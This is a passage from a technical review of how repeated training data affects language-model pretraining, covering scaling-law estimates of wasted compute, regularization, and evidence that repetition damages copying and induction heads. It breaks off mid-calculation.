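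To express the cost in computation, they first fitted a scaling law to the six models trained without repetition at 20 tokens per parameter:

$$L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647\times10^{5}\,C^{-0.317}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training, roughly $6NT$, and 2.365 is a floor that no amount of computation can get below. If a run with repetition uses $C_{\text{actual}}$ operations and ends with loss $L$, let $C^*(L)$ be the computation that a run without repetition would need for the same loss. The compute-equivalent loss is then

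$$\text{CEL} = 1 - \frac{C^*(L)}{C_{\text{actual}}}.$$

The model with 344 million parameters shows how a small rise in test loss can mean a large waste. It trained on 6.88 billion tokens, which takes about $1.42\times10^{19}$ operations. For that amount of computation, the law gives a loss of $2.365 + 0.564 = 2.929$ without repetition. With only 67% of the computation, the part above the floor grows to

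$$0.564 \times 0.67^{-0.317} \approx 0.640,$$

and the total loss becomes 3.005. The difference is 0.076 nats, or 2.6% of the total. But computation can reduce only the part above the floor, and that part has grown by more than 13%. It also shrinks slowly as computation increases, so closing the gap requires half as much computation again. Chudnovsky and colleagues found that the worst repeat count left the model at about this level, for a compute-equivalent loss of 0.33.

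The results at 20 tokens per parameter were as follows, with the worst repeat counts calculated from the fitted law.

| Parameters (millions) | Training tokens (billions) | Worst repeat count | Compute-equivalent loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 34 | 0.68 | 1,360 | 0.19 |
| 48 | 0.96 | 980 | 0.19 |
| 63 | 1.26 | 750 | 0.21 |
| 93 | 1.86 | 520 | 0.21 |
| 153 | 3.06 | 320 | 0.26 |
| 344 | 6.88 | 150 | 0.33 |

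If the repeated tokens had taught the models nothing and done no other harm, about 10% of the computation would have been wasted. The waste was larger at the worst repeat count, so the copies also made the rest of the training less effective. The table also shows that the percentage rise in loss is a poor measure of wasted computation. By the fitted law, wasting 19% of the computation raises the smallest model's loss by about 3.5%, while wasting 33% raises the largest model's loss by only 2.6%.

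These figures are approximate. The scaling law has three constants fitted to six points, and it misses some of them by up to 0.015 nats, a fifth of the difference in the worked example. A 1% error in the distance from the floor changes the estimated computation by about 3%. Each combination of size, budget and repeat count was run only once, so it is unknown how much the results would vary with another random start. Chudnovsky and colleagues regard the peak itself as the robust finding and the exact amounts of wasted computation as estimates. The tables that translate between tokens and vectors also complicate the comparison between sizes, because they hold 29 million of the smallest model's 34 million parameters but only about half of the largest model's.

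The two studies found fairly similar harmful repeat counts. The 2022 band runs from about 250 to 8,700 repeats at 34 million parameters, and from about 70 to 2,750 at 344 million. The peaks of the 2026 experiments fall within the band at both sizes. For 800 million parameters, the 2026 law gives a worst count of about 66, also within the band. But its exponent is nearly twice as steep, so the two laws diverge further as models grow. At about 62 billion parameters, the 2026 law gives a worst repeat count of one, which would mean no repetition, so Chudnovsky and colleagues do not offer it as an exact prediction for very large models.

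The studies agree less about how much damage repetition does. Training a model half the size on the same number of tokens takes half the computation, so by this rough conversion the best-known case from 2022 wasted at least half of its computation. The models and training lengths differ too much to say why the 2026 figure is lower.

### Why four passes over a whole corpus are cheap

The most widely used evidence that repetition is harmless comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues' *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters, always repeating the entire corpus rather than part of it. In their main comparison, all runs had the same amount of training, but some used less unique text and repeated it more often. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times had a final validation loss only 0.5%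 higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once. On 19 language tasks, they found no significant differences from repeating the data for up to about four passes.

They described the declining value of repetition with a formula for effective data, the amount of new text that would have been equally useful. For $U$ unique tokens shown $R$ times, it is

$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/R^*}\right), \qquad R^* \approx 15.$$

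Training on the same text four times is as useful as training once on 3.7 times as much new text, so almost nothing is lost. For sixteen passes the multiple is about 10.5, and it can't exceed 16 with any number of passes.

The finding that four epochs are nearly free is consistent with the earlier results. Hernandez and colleagues also found that a few repeats did little harm. Their best-known case involved 100 repeats, and for a model with 8.7 billion parameters, their harmful band starts at about 11. Muennighoff and colleagues also saw test loss rise midway through training in runs with 44 passes, and their formula badly underestimated that loss. The formula cannot describe such failures because it assumes that another pass never makes the model worse. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, point out that Muennighoff and colleagues removed most of the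 overfitted runs before fitting the formula. The four-epoch finding is therefore well supported, but the formula is a poor guide to what happens after dozens of repeats.

### Extra passes and unique text per parameter

A later study explains more precisely when repetition is cheap. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters on web text, with between 5 and 300 training tokens per parameter and up to 16 passes. They compared each run with one of the same length on entirely new text. The extra test loss due to repetition closely followed

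$$\Delta L = 0.0203\,z^{1.07}, \qquad z = \frac{(R-1)N}{U},$$

where $N$ counts all parameters. The variable $z$ is the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. Repetition therefore costs more when the model sees each token more often and when it has less unique text for its size. They measured loss in bits per byte of text, a scale on which their models typically score a little above 1.

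A model trained for four passes at 20 training tokens per parameter sees five unique tokens per parameter and makes three extra passes, so $z = 3/5 = 0.6$. The extra loss is about 0.01 bits per byte, or roughly 1%, which is close to what Muennighoff and colleagues found. With 16 passes at the same length of training, the model sees 1.25 unique tokens per parameter, so $z$ rises to 12 and the extra loss to about 0.29 bits per byte, about 25 times as much as with four passes.

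Chai and Xiong also calculated how much new text a repeated token replaces. Suppose that a repeated run over $U$ unique tokens, $D$ tokens in total, reaches the same loss as a single pass over $U_{\text{eq}}$ new tokens. The average value of a repeated token is then

$$\eta = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{D - U}.$$

In one long run, a model trained on 25 billion tokens twice did as well as it would have with 46.2 billion new ones. The second pass was worth 21.2 billion new tokens, so each repeated token was worth 0.85 of a new one ($\eta = 0.85$). Such estimates are imprecise because loss changes so slowly at this point that an error of 0.002 bits per byte could put $\eta$ anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12. Across the main set of runs, a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 new tokens.

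They call the number of passes at which $\eta$ falls to one half the critical epoch count, and found that it is about

$$R_c \approx 2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}.$$

After around five passes at 20 training tokens per parameter, or about ten at 300, a repeated token is worth less than half a new one on average. This threshold hardly depends on model size. Further passes may still lower the loss, but too many can raise it. Of the 80 repeated runs that had a matching single pass over the same unique text, 21 ended up worse than that single pass.

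The amount of unique text per parameter also helps settle whether larger models suffer more from repetition. When every model had the same billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. It stayed near four when unique text grew in proportion to model size. In Hernandez and colleagues' experiments, a given repeated fraction and repeat count gave every model the same pool of repeated text, so the unique text per parameter fell as models grew. This is consistent with their finding that larger models reached the harmful band sooner.

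But $z$ alone doesn't determine where the peak lies when only a small pool is repeated. Chudnovsky and colleagues made the pool grow with the model, so at any given repeat count and training multiplier, $z$ for the pool was the same at every model size. The most harmful repeat count still fell from about 1,400 to 155 as models got larger, so model size matters in some way other than through the ratio of parameters to unique text.

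### When only part of the text is repeated

*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that most experiments on repetition repeat a whole dataset, whereas developers usually repeat selected sources within a mixture. Chai and Xiong tested this case separately. They trained models with 45 million parameters on about 800 million tokens of web text, code or books, with part of that total made up of copies of a smaller pool. They tried nine combinations of $f$ and $R$, with up to 32 repeats, and ran each three times. Every combination did worse than training on only new text, for all three sources.

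The formula for whole corpora overestimated the cost about fourfold, even after they scaled it down by $f$. A better fit was

$$\Delta L \propto f^{1.63}\, z_{\text{pool}}^{0.53}, \qquad z_{\text{pool}} = \frac{(R-1)N}{fD/R}.$$

Since $z_{\text{pool}}$ grows roughly with $R^2/f$, the extra loss is approximately proportional to $fR$, the repeated fraction times the repeat count. In another set of runs, with models of 59 million parameters, Chai and Xiong found that the extra loss on web text stayed within 0.01 bits per byte up to about $2.7 f^{-0.87}$ repeats. This limit is about 20 repeats when copies make up a tenth of the training text, about five when they make up half, and fewer than three when the whole corpus is repeated.

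At any given repeat count, a small repeated fraction is safer than a large one, but small pools can reach repeat counts that nobody would choose for a whole corpus. A developer would notice a plan to train on everything 100 times, but might not notice that 100 copies of one web page have survived deduplication, or that a small source with a fixed share of the mixture has been repeated many times. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) gives an example in which a specialised corpus of 3 million tokens supplies 0.1% of a 200-billion-token training run, so the model would go through the corpus about 67 times. At such counts, the models overfitted the corpus and did worse after later fine-tuning on it. For corpora this small, adding the specialised text only near the end of training worked better.

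The proportional rule eventually fails because the damage peaks and then falls. In Hernandez and colleagues' best-known case, $z_{\text{pool}}$ is about 800, far beyond the range in which Chai and Xiong fitted the whole-corpus formula. That formula, scaled by $f$, predicts a rise of about 2.6 bits per byte. The actual rise was about 0.2 nats per token, which is less than 0.1 bits per byte. Chai and Xiong correctly predict that a small pool shown many times does marked damage, but their formula gives no usable estimate of how much.

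Their most direct evidence on concentration comes from a comparison of two mixtures. In one, half of the training tokens came from a pool shown twice. In the other, a third came from a pool shown four times. Both contained the same number of distinct tokens, since

$$1 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{2\cdot 2} = 1 - \tfrac13 + \tfrac{1}{3\cdot 4} = \tfrac34,$$

and so the same total number of extra showings. The second mixture merely concentrated those showings on less text. Its loss was higher by 0.004 bits per byte. That is a small difference, but it appeared in all 18 comparisons, across three sources and six random starts. With repeat counts of two and four, a large effect would have been surprising. The comparison shows that the share of duplicated text is not enough to determine the cost even when the counts are low.

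The timing of the copies mattered much more. When the researchers showed each section of the corpus several times in a row before moving on, loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spread the repeats over separate passes. Reordering the sections within each pass changed loss by less than 0.01. Showing copies in a row also almost eliminated the gap between loss on training text and loss on new text, even though it made loss on new text much worse. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that repetition has done little harm, which weakens the case for relying on overfitting as a warning sign.

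In models trained on one source at a time, loss also began rising after fewer repeats when the text was more predictable. After 16 passes, loss on code from GitHub was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while loss on books had not risen.

Other text in the mixture can reduce the harm. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports experiments that mixed scientific papers, shown up to 32 times, with web text shown once. Performance fell more slowly with repetition when web text made up more of the mixture. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) describes a similar benefit for a small set of German text in a larger general corpus. Larger models overfitted the German text sooner, but reached a lower loss on it before overfitting. The German experiments and those with specialised corpora measured how well a model learns the repeated source. Hernandez,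 Chudnovsky and their colleagues studied the effect of repetition on everything else, where a developer may accept some damage in exchange for a gain on the chosen source.

### What regularization changes

Regularization is any method that discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely. The most common kind in language models is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Hernandez and colleagues did not test the effect of weight decay. Chai and Xiong used none, and Chudnovsky and colleagues set it to 0.01, a tenth of the common default. Much of the evidence for severe damage therefore comes from models with little protection against overfitting.

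Stronger weight decay helps when a whole corpus is repeated. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports results for models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens in total. On a combined benchmark score, where higher is better, a single pass over new text scored 0.550. Ten passes over a tenth as much text scored 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with twice as much. Doubling the weight decay therefore recovered a little over half of the lost performance, and tripling it recovered less than doubling did. With doubled weight decay, ten passes over a carefully selected tenth of a web corpus beat one pass over a less strictly filtered version. Repetition can be worthwhile when it allows a developer to use better text, a benefit that cannot appear in experiments with randomly chosen pools.

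Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the trade-off in hundreds of smaller models. They added a penalty for repetition to an ordinary scaling law, in its simplest form

$$P\,(R-1)\,\frac{N}{U},$$

which has the same variable as the formula of Chai and Xiong. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the coefficient $P$ by about 70%. But it also increased loss when the model read everything only once, so strong weight decay pays off only when repetition is heavy enough. With 250 million unique tokens, the two settings broke even at about $3\times10^{18}$ operations. With three times that computation, strong weight decay was well ahead.

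Kim and colleagues went further by assuming unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, too many passes over the text made the models worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million even at its best number of passes. When they tuned weight decay for each model size, loss fell steadily as models grew. The largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the default. This agrees with theoretical work on simpler models, in which the right amount of regularization removes the peak in test error seen in double descent.

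Methods other than weight decay can also help. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, greatly reduced overfitting from repeated data. The models were mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hid random tokens in the input during part of training and estimated that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Chai and Xiong changed how words were split into tokens from one pass to the next, so that a repeated passage no longer gave exactly the same sequence. This raised loss slightly with up to four passes, but with 16 passes it lowered loss by 0.154 bits per byte.

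A model well regularized with these methods would probably suffer less damage than the 2022 and 2026 experiments suggest. However, the evidence on weight decay comes from repeating a whole corpus, mostly no more than 16 times. It doesn't show how much damage strong weight decay would prevent when nine-tenths of the training text appears once and the rest is a tiny portion repeated a hundred times. The setting that best protects against the copies may be too strong for the unrepeated text, since Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay hurts performance when nothing is repeated.

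## What was damaged inside the models

Test loss averages over every kind of prediction, so a rise in it doesn't show what a model has become worse at. Hernandez and colleagues examined their models more closely and concluded that repetition does disproportionate damage to copying and to induction heads. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Repeated data harms copying from context more than it harms test loss.
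- It also harms the prefix-matching score more than it harms test loss.
- The two kinds of harm occur together.
- Repetition therefore preferentially damages induction heads.

The evidence for the damage to copying is fairly good. The evidence that induction heads are the part that failed is much thinner.

### Copying a paragraph eleven times

To measure copying, the researchers repeated the first paragraph of Harry Potter eleven times in a row and computed each model's average loss on the whole text. A model that copies well should predict everything after the first copy easily. For each model size and repeated fraction, they took the result at the most harmful repeat count, then found the size of model trained on unique text that had the same copying loss.

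When 3% of the training data was repeated, several models copied only as well as models a third of their size. Measured by test loss, the same fraction reduced effective size by a factor of at most 1.15. Repetition harmed copying more than test loss at every repeated fraction, with the largest gap between 3% and 20%. Copying loss and test loss peaked at roughly the same number of repeats, and larger models reached both peaks after fewer repeats.

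The average loss over eleven copies is an imprecise measure of copying. If a model has a loss of 2.5 nats per token on the first copy and 0.1 on each of the other ten, the average is 0.32 nats, and more than two thirds of it comes from the first copy, where there is little to copy from. Hernandez and colleagues therefore also measured the loss on each successive copy. In most models, it fell gradually as the copies accumulated. In a two-layer model with a repeated fraction of 50% and the worst repeat count, the loss was much higher and did not fall at all.

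The two-layer model still gained almost nothing from further copies when the researchers repeated the test with only the first 125 characters of the paragraph, so that all the copies together were shorter than the original paragraph. They shortened the text because the length of the prompt might have caused the earlier failure. Eleven copies of the full 1,463-character paragraph make up thousands of tokens, and a damaged model might struggle with any text that long.

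This flat curve is the most striking result in the study, but it does not show that copying suffered disproportionately. The two-layer model appears to be the one with 1.5 million parameters whose overall performance matched that of a model with 30,000. Hernandez and colleagues took their settings from the same family of models as the larger ones that Olsson and colleagues studied. In that family, a model with $n$ layers uses vectors of $128n$ dimensions, which gives it roughly

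$$N \approx 12\,n\,(128n)^2 \approx 197{,}000\,n^3$$

parameters, not counting the embeddings that translate between tokens and vectors. Sixteen layers make about 800 million parameters, two layers 1.6 million and one layer 0.2 million. A model with 30,000 parameters would therefore be smaller than the one-layer member of the family, and one-layer models cannot form induction heads. A healthy model that small would probably gain little from a repeated paragraph either. The case for disproportionate damage rests on the lower repeated fractions, where test loss hardly changed but copying did.

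The choice of passage is a smaller weakness. Many websites quote the opening of Harry Potter, so a model may have memorized part of it and rely less on copying to predict it. Random tokens would have been a better test of copying.

In-context learning in general also got worse at the worst repeat count, though less than copying did. On ordinary test text, the damaged models' predictions improved less as the context grew. This measure depends heavily on copying, so the result is not independent evidence of wider damage. Şahin and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model called HAPAX and left out of its loss every token that completed a pair already seen in the same context. An induction head could have predicted these tokens, which made up 31.7% of the training text. HAPAX's loss fell much less from early to late in a text than a normal model's did, but it fell about as much on tokens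 that neither model could have copied.

### Damage to prefix matching

Copying can fail for many reasons, so Hernandez and colleagues also measured prefix matching and converted the scores into effective model sizes.

The researchers give different figures for the result at a repeated fraction of 3%. Their summary gives an average reduction in effective size of 32%, which matches the average factor of 1.47 in a figure caption, since $1/1.47 = 0.68$. The main text gives a factor of 2, which may be the value for one particular model size, but the researchers do not explain it. Both factors are well above the 1.15 for test loss. Because 1.47 is an average over model sizes and 1.15 is a maximum, the typical gap between the two effects is larger than these numbers suggest.

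At higher repeated fractions, the contrast is no longer consistent. Copying suffered more than test loss across the whole range, but prefix matching did so only between 3% and 20%. The researchers call this evidence less conclusive than the evidence on copying, and claim only that repetition disproportionately harms prefix matching in some cases.

The mismatch weakens the premise that harm to copying and harm to prefix matching go together. If models copied badly because their induction heads had stopped attending to the right tokens, prefix matching should have suffered disproportionately wherever copying did. At high repeated fractions, something else may have failed, such as the part of the induction head that copies the attended token.

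Copying and prefix matching did fall together in the 1.5-million-parameter model, for example, when half of its training tokens were repeated. Its copying broke down completely, and its prefix-matching score fell to that of a model with an estimated 2,000 parameters. This estimate means only that the score was very low. It comes from extending a straight line far below the sizes of real models, and by the formula above, a model that small would have about a fifth of a layer.

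### Predictions of individual names

Hernandez and colleagues trained attention-only models with one and two layers on data with a repeated fraction of 10%. They compared the probability each model gave to every token of the Harry Potter paragraph with the probability given by a control model trained on unique text. Names that recur in the paragraph were the most informative, because the easiest way to predict them is to copy.

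The table shows the examples that they report. The last column compares odds, where a probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$.

| Layers | Predicted token | Control model | Model trained on repeated data | Ratio of odds |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | "ters" in the last three appearances of "Potters" | over 97% | under 4% | over 770 |
| 2 | "ley" in the second "Dursley" | 92% | 10% | about 100 |
| 2 | "leys" in the second "Dursleys" | 44% | 4.9% | about 15 |
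| 2 | "ley" in "unDursleyish" | 68% | 0.4% | about 530 |

The one-layer model did worse than its control on most of the recurring names, even though it has no induction heads to damage. It copies with skip-trigrams, so an earlier "ter" or "ters" makes "ters" more likely after "Pot". One-layer models trained on repeated data also showed double descent in their test loss. Repetition can therefore damage both copying and overall performance in a model without induction heads. This supports the claim that copying is fragile, but it also means that poor copying in a larger model does not by itself show that its induction heads are damaged.

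The results for the two-layer model were more mixed. It sometimes predicted a recurring name slightly better than the control, with up to 1.1 times the odds, but all the large differences favored the control. In the invented adjective "unDursleyish", the token just before "ley" is "urs", as it is in the name that appeared earlier. A simple induction head could therefore predict "ley" by exact matching, although Hernandez and colleagues describe the word as a test of fuzzy copying because it differs from the name. A model that gives "ley" a probability of 0.4% is behaving much as one would expect if its induction head had failed.

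The researchers picked these examples by reading a single paragraph, and they compared one pair of models at each depth. They did not average over many names and texts or retrain the models from other random starts. The differences are large enough that chance probably doesn't explain all of them, but the examples don't show how often the damaged models failed this way.

### An inconclusive look at the heads themselves

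A failed prediction could mean that the induction head copies too weakly, or that other heads interfere by promoting wrong tokens. Hernandez and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations with logit attribution, which measures how much each head adds to the score of a particular next token. In an attention-only model, a token's logit is, apart from a rescaling, a sum of contributions from the current token and from the heads. The direct contribution of one head at position $i$, by way of an earlier position $j$, to the logit of token $t$ is

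$$c(i,j,t) = A_{ij}\; u_t^{\top} W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

This is one term of the formula for a head's output, multiplied by $u_t$, the vector that converts the model's output into the logit of $t$. Researchers then subtract the average over all tokens, because raising every logit equally changes no probabilities. In a repeated passage, a healthy induction head should make a large positive contribution to the right token's logit through the earlier copy of that token.

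The researchers applied this method to two copies of the paragraph, using two-layer versions of a control model and a model damaged by repetition. The same head appeared to be the induction head in both models. The other heads looked somewhat more active in the damaged model. The researchers saw only weak signs of both explanations, and they found the probabilities of individual tokens easier to interpret.

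This was the study's only attempt to trace a bad prediction to a particular head. It used the kind of model where logit attribution is most reliable, but it could not identify what had gone wrong. Logit attribution takes the attention weights as given, so it cannot show whether a fault in an earlier previous-token head made the induction head attend to the wrong token.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that, in the two-layer model that gained nothing from further copies, a skip-trigram head seems to have replaced the induction head entirely under pressure to memorize. They report no test that identifies such a head. The suggestion is also somewhat at odds with the logit attribution, which showed an apparent induction head in a damaged two-layer model, although the two analyses may have used different models.

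It is also unclear when the damage occurred. The researchers compared finished models and left it to future work to track how memorized text and induction heads compete for capacity during training. An induction head might never have formed, or might have formed and then weakened. Some weakening happens without deliberate repetition. In the normal model that Şahin and colleagues trained for comparison with HAPAX, many heads' prefix-matching scores peaked early in training and then fell.

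### How effective model size can exaggerate damage

The comparison of 3 for copying, 1.47 for prefix matching and 1.15 for test loss puts three different measurements on one scale. This is useful, because a nat of copying loss and a point of prefix matching have no common unit. But the result depends on how strongly each measurement changes with model size in healthy models. If a score $S$ changes by a small amount $\Delta S$, the loss of effective size is approximately

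$$\ln\frac{N}{N_{\text{eff}}} \approx \frac{|\Delta S|}{|dS/d\ln N|}.$$

The factor $N/N_{\text{eff}}$ can be large either because the score changed a lot or because healthy models of very different sizes score nearly the same.

Test loss falls with model size with an exponent of roughly 0.14, so a 1.15-fold reduction in effective model size corresponds to a rise in loss of about 2%. If copying loss had the same exponent, a 3-fold reduction would correspond to a rise of about 17%. But if its exponent were only 0.018, the same 3-fold reduction would correspond to a rise of about 2%, and copying would have suffered no more than test loss in percentage terms.

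Some measures of context use, such as the in-context learning measure of Olsson and colleagues, change very little with model size, so even slight damage would look like a very large loss of effective size. Hernandez and colleagues describe their control results for copying as relatively well behaved, but they don't report the slopes or margins of error for copying and prefix matching.

They also used a different method to convert each measurement. They fitted a power law to test loss and a straight line to prefix matching, though the straight line cannot hold at every size because the score has to stay between 0 and 1. For copying, they interpolated between the control models because they saw no obvious way to extend the curve. Interpolation is safer because it stays within the range of real models, but a single unusual control run can distort it.

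Focusing on the worst repeat count may add to the exaggeration, because the worst of several noisy results tends to overstate the true damage, especially when the measurements are noisier. The paper does not specify whether the worst count was chosen by test loss alone or separately for copying and prefix matching.

Chudnovsky and colleagues abandoned effective model size partly because it is hard to compare across model sizes and lengths of training. Their alternative, wasted computation, still magnifies small changes when a score improves slowly with scale. The clearest remedy would be to report the raw copying losses and prefix-matching scores next to the converted ones.

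### What a prefix-matching score can miss

A prefix-matching score describes one attention head. A model with 800 million parameters would have 512 heads (16 layers of 32) if it followed the proportions in Olsson and colleagues' paper. Hernandez and colleagues report one result per model and don't state how they combined the scores of its heads.

The measured damage depends heavily on how the head scores are summarized. If ten of the 512 heads score 0.8 and the rest score 0.03, and repetition turns five of the ten into ordinary heads, the average over all heads falls by about a sixth. The average over the ten highest scores falls by nearly half, and the highest single score doesn't change. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), a study of models built by duplicating or reusing layers, is more explicit about its method. It averages the score over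 the top 2% of heads and selects those heads again at each stage of training.

A model can keep heads with high prefix-matching scores and still copy badly, because the score doesn't measure whether a head raises the logit of the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues found heads in some of their largest models that matched prefixes well but lowered that logit. In HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues found that six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores suppressed the right token, compared with two of ten in the normal model.

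A model can also copy well with a low prefix-matching score. In another experiment, Şahin and colleagues added a penalty for prefix matching to the training loss. The scores fell, but the model could still repeat random sequences because its heads had learned to attend one position away from the usual place and collect the information there. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* reports that, in experiments with artificial text, some models had low prefix-matching scores but did well on other measures of induction. The researchers could not explain why.

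Many researchers still identify induction heads by this score alone. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) repeated sequences of 50 random tokens four times and selected the heads with the highest scores. This is a sensible way to find candidates in an ordinary model, where matching and copying usually go together. It is less reliable for comparing a normal model with a damaged one, because the damage may cause a head to do one without the other.

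Induction heads and copying both weakened when Şahin and colleagues removed the incentive to copy. Twelve of the 128 heads in the normal model reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, but only one did in HAPAX, the model trained without that incentive. After 5,000 training steps, the normal model correctly completed repeated random sequences 93.7% of the time, and HAPAX 13.3%. A third model, which ignored as many tokens as HAPAX but chosen at random, scored 93.5%. HAPAX therefore copied badly because training had not rewarded copying, rather than because it had learned from fewer tokens. These results make it plausible that a change in training could weaken induction heads and copying together, as Hernandez and colleagues propose, though removing the reward for copying is very different from repeating a small set of documents.

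Models can also lose induction heads without copying any worse. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a built-in component for copying text. On one test with random tokens, they had only 4 induction heads, while standard models had 13 to 15. They still copied better than the standard models because the new component did most of the copying. Counting heads or averaging their scores does not show how much a model depends on them.

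Removing heads, as Olsson and colleagues did in small models, would test that dependence directly, but Hernandez and colleagues did not do this. If removing the strongest induction heads affected a damaged model much less than a control model, that would suggest the damaged model's heads were already contributing little.

They also did not try to repair a damaged model. *What Survives the Reset* demonstrates a possible method by transplanting a single induction circuit, including the earlier components that feed it, from a trained model into a randomly initialised one. After further training on 30 million words, the transplant provided about 80% of the benefit of starting with the whole trained model. A similar transplant into a model damaged by repetition would show how much of its copying a healthy circuit could restore.

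### The opposite pattern on Python

Hernandez and colleagues expected models that had overfitted repeated English text to do especially badly on unfamiliar material, so they measured the models' loss on Python code. They found a small extra drop in performance, mostly at high repeated fractions. Averaged over model sizes, the models performed like ones 0.84 times their size at a repeated fraction of 50% and 0.75 times at 90%. These reductions are presumably in addition to the damage to English test loss, which was far greater at those fractions. Python performance suffered little extra damage between 1% and 10%, where the disproportionate damage to prefix matching appeared.

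The damage to copying at a repeated fraction of 3% seems to be more specific than a general weakness on unusual text. Eleven copies of the same paragraph are unusual text, and repeated random tokens are even more unusual. But if repetition had made models worse on all unusual text, their performance on Python should also have fallen noticeably at low repeated fractions, and it did not.

But the Python result is hard to explain if the models had lost much of their ability to copy. Programs constantly repeat variable names and short phrases, so copying should help predict code at least as much as it helps predict ordinary prose, and the models should have been clearly worse at predicting code. Perhaps the threefold loss of effective size at 3% corresponds to a fairly small change in copying loss, or the models may have had other ways to predict repeated names in code. The Python results are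 too noisy to show whether either explanation is right.

The later paper *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* also reports that moderate repetition had only a limited extra effect on performance outside the training sources. Researchers replaced unique high-quality tokens with repeated ones while keeping the proportions of high-quality and web text fixed. They measured general performance and did not test copying separately.

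### The lack of a replication

No study since 2022 appears to have replicated the measurements of induction heads in models trained on a small, heavily repeated pool of data. Chudnovsky and colleagues confirmed the peak in test loss but did not measure copying or attention heads. The claim that repetition preferentially damages induction heads still rests on one set of experiments at one company.

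Chen and colleagues provide the closest later evidence. They retrained small Pythia models and found that extra copies of randomly chosen samples had almost no effect on how an induction head formed. This is compatible with the 2022 results but barely tests them, because each sample appeared only twice. The formula from Hernandez and colleagues puts the start of the harmful band at about 420 repeats for the smallest of these models (14 million parameters) and about 110 for the largest (160 million).

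The open Pythia models come in two versions, one trained on a large collection of text called the Pile and the other on a deduplicated copy of it. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) compares the two versions at 410 million parameters. Both fell into the same class on the paper's own measure, which does not involve attention heads, with scores of 0.458 and 0.427.

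The study also explains why this comparison is imperfect. Both versions trained on about 300 billion tokens, but the deduplicated text contains only about 207 billion, so the deduplicated version went through its text about 1.45 times. This reintroduced some of the repetition that deduplication had removed. The duplicates in the original Pile may also have repeat counts outside the harmful range, in which case even a perfect comparison would find no difference. Comparing the induction heads of the two versions would involve the same problems.

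Models with controlled repeat counts, such as those of Chudnovsky and colleagues, would make a much better test. Measuring prefix matching takes little compute, since Olsson and colleagues used only ten sequences of about a hundred random tokens. Most of the compute would go into training the models, which Chudnovsky and colleagues have already done.

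## Why memorizing repeated text might weaken copying

A model can lower its loss on a repeated document either by getting better at predicting text in general or by memorizing the document. Hernandez and colleagues argue that memorizing can lower the average training loss even if it makes the model much worse at everything else. Their rough losses are 2.0 nats per token for a model with 800 million parameters, 2.2 for one half that size and 0 for perfectly memorized text. Suppose that copies make up 10% of the training tokens, and that memorizing them would make the larger model no better than the smaller one on the other 90%. Its average training loss would be

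$$0.9\times 2.2 + 0.1\times 0 = 1.98,$$

which is still below the 2.0 of a model that memorized nothing. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this average, so it could favour memorization even at the cost of half the model's effective size.

The same reasoning extends to other repeated fractions. Memorizing the copies lowers the average as long as the loss on the remaining text stays below $L/(1-f)$, where $L$ is the loss without memorization. With a scaling exponent of about 0.14, effective size could fall by a factor of up to

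$$(1-f)^{-1/0.14}$$

before memorizing stopped being worthwhile. This factor is 1.24 at a repeated fraction of 3%, 2.1 at 10% and about 140 at 50%. The worst reductions that Hernandez and colleagues measured were about 1.15, 2 and 10. All three are within the limit, but the last is so far below it that the argument is better read as an upper bound on the damage than as a prediction.

The arithmetic also does not explain why there should be any damage. If a model could memorize the copies and lose nothing elsewhere, its average loss would be $0.9\times2.0=1.8$, far better than 1.98, and training would favour that outcome. The explanation therefore depends on two further claims, neither of which Hernandez and colleagues measured: that memorizing uses capacity the model cannot spare, and that this capacity comes from the circuits that copy from context.

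### How much of a model the repeated text would fill

Estimates of how much text a model can store allow a rough check of the claim about capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of random tokens, which no general rule can predict. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or $64\times 11=704$ bits of information. They measured how many bits a trained model's predictions would save in compressing the sequences, and added sequences until the total stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits, and individual models ranged from 2.9 to 4.2.

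The following calculation combines this figure with the results on repetition, and does not come from any of the papers. If a healthy model has a loss of $L$ nats on a token, the token carries about $L/\ln 2$ bits that the model cannot predict and would have to store. A pool of $u$ tokens then fills a share

$$s = \frac{u\,L/\ln 2}{3.6\,N}$$

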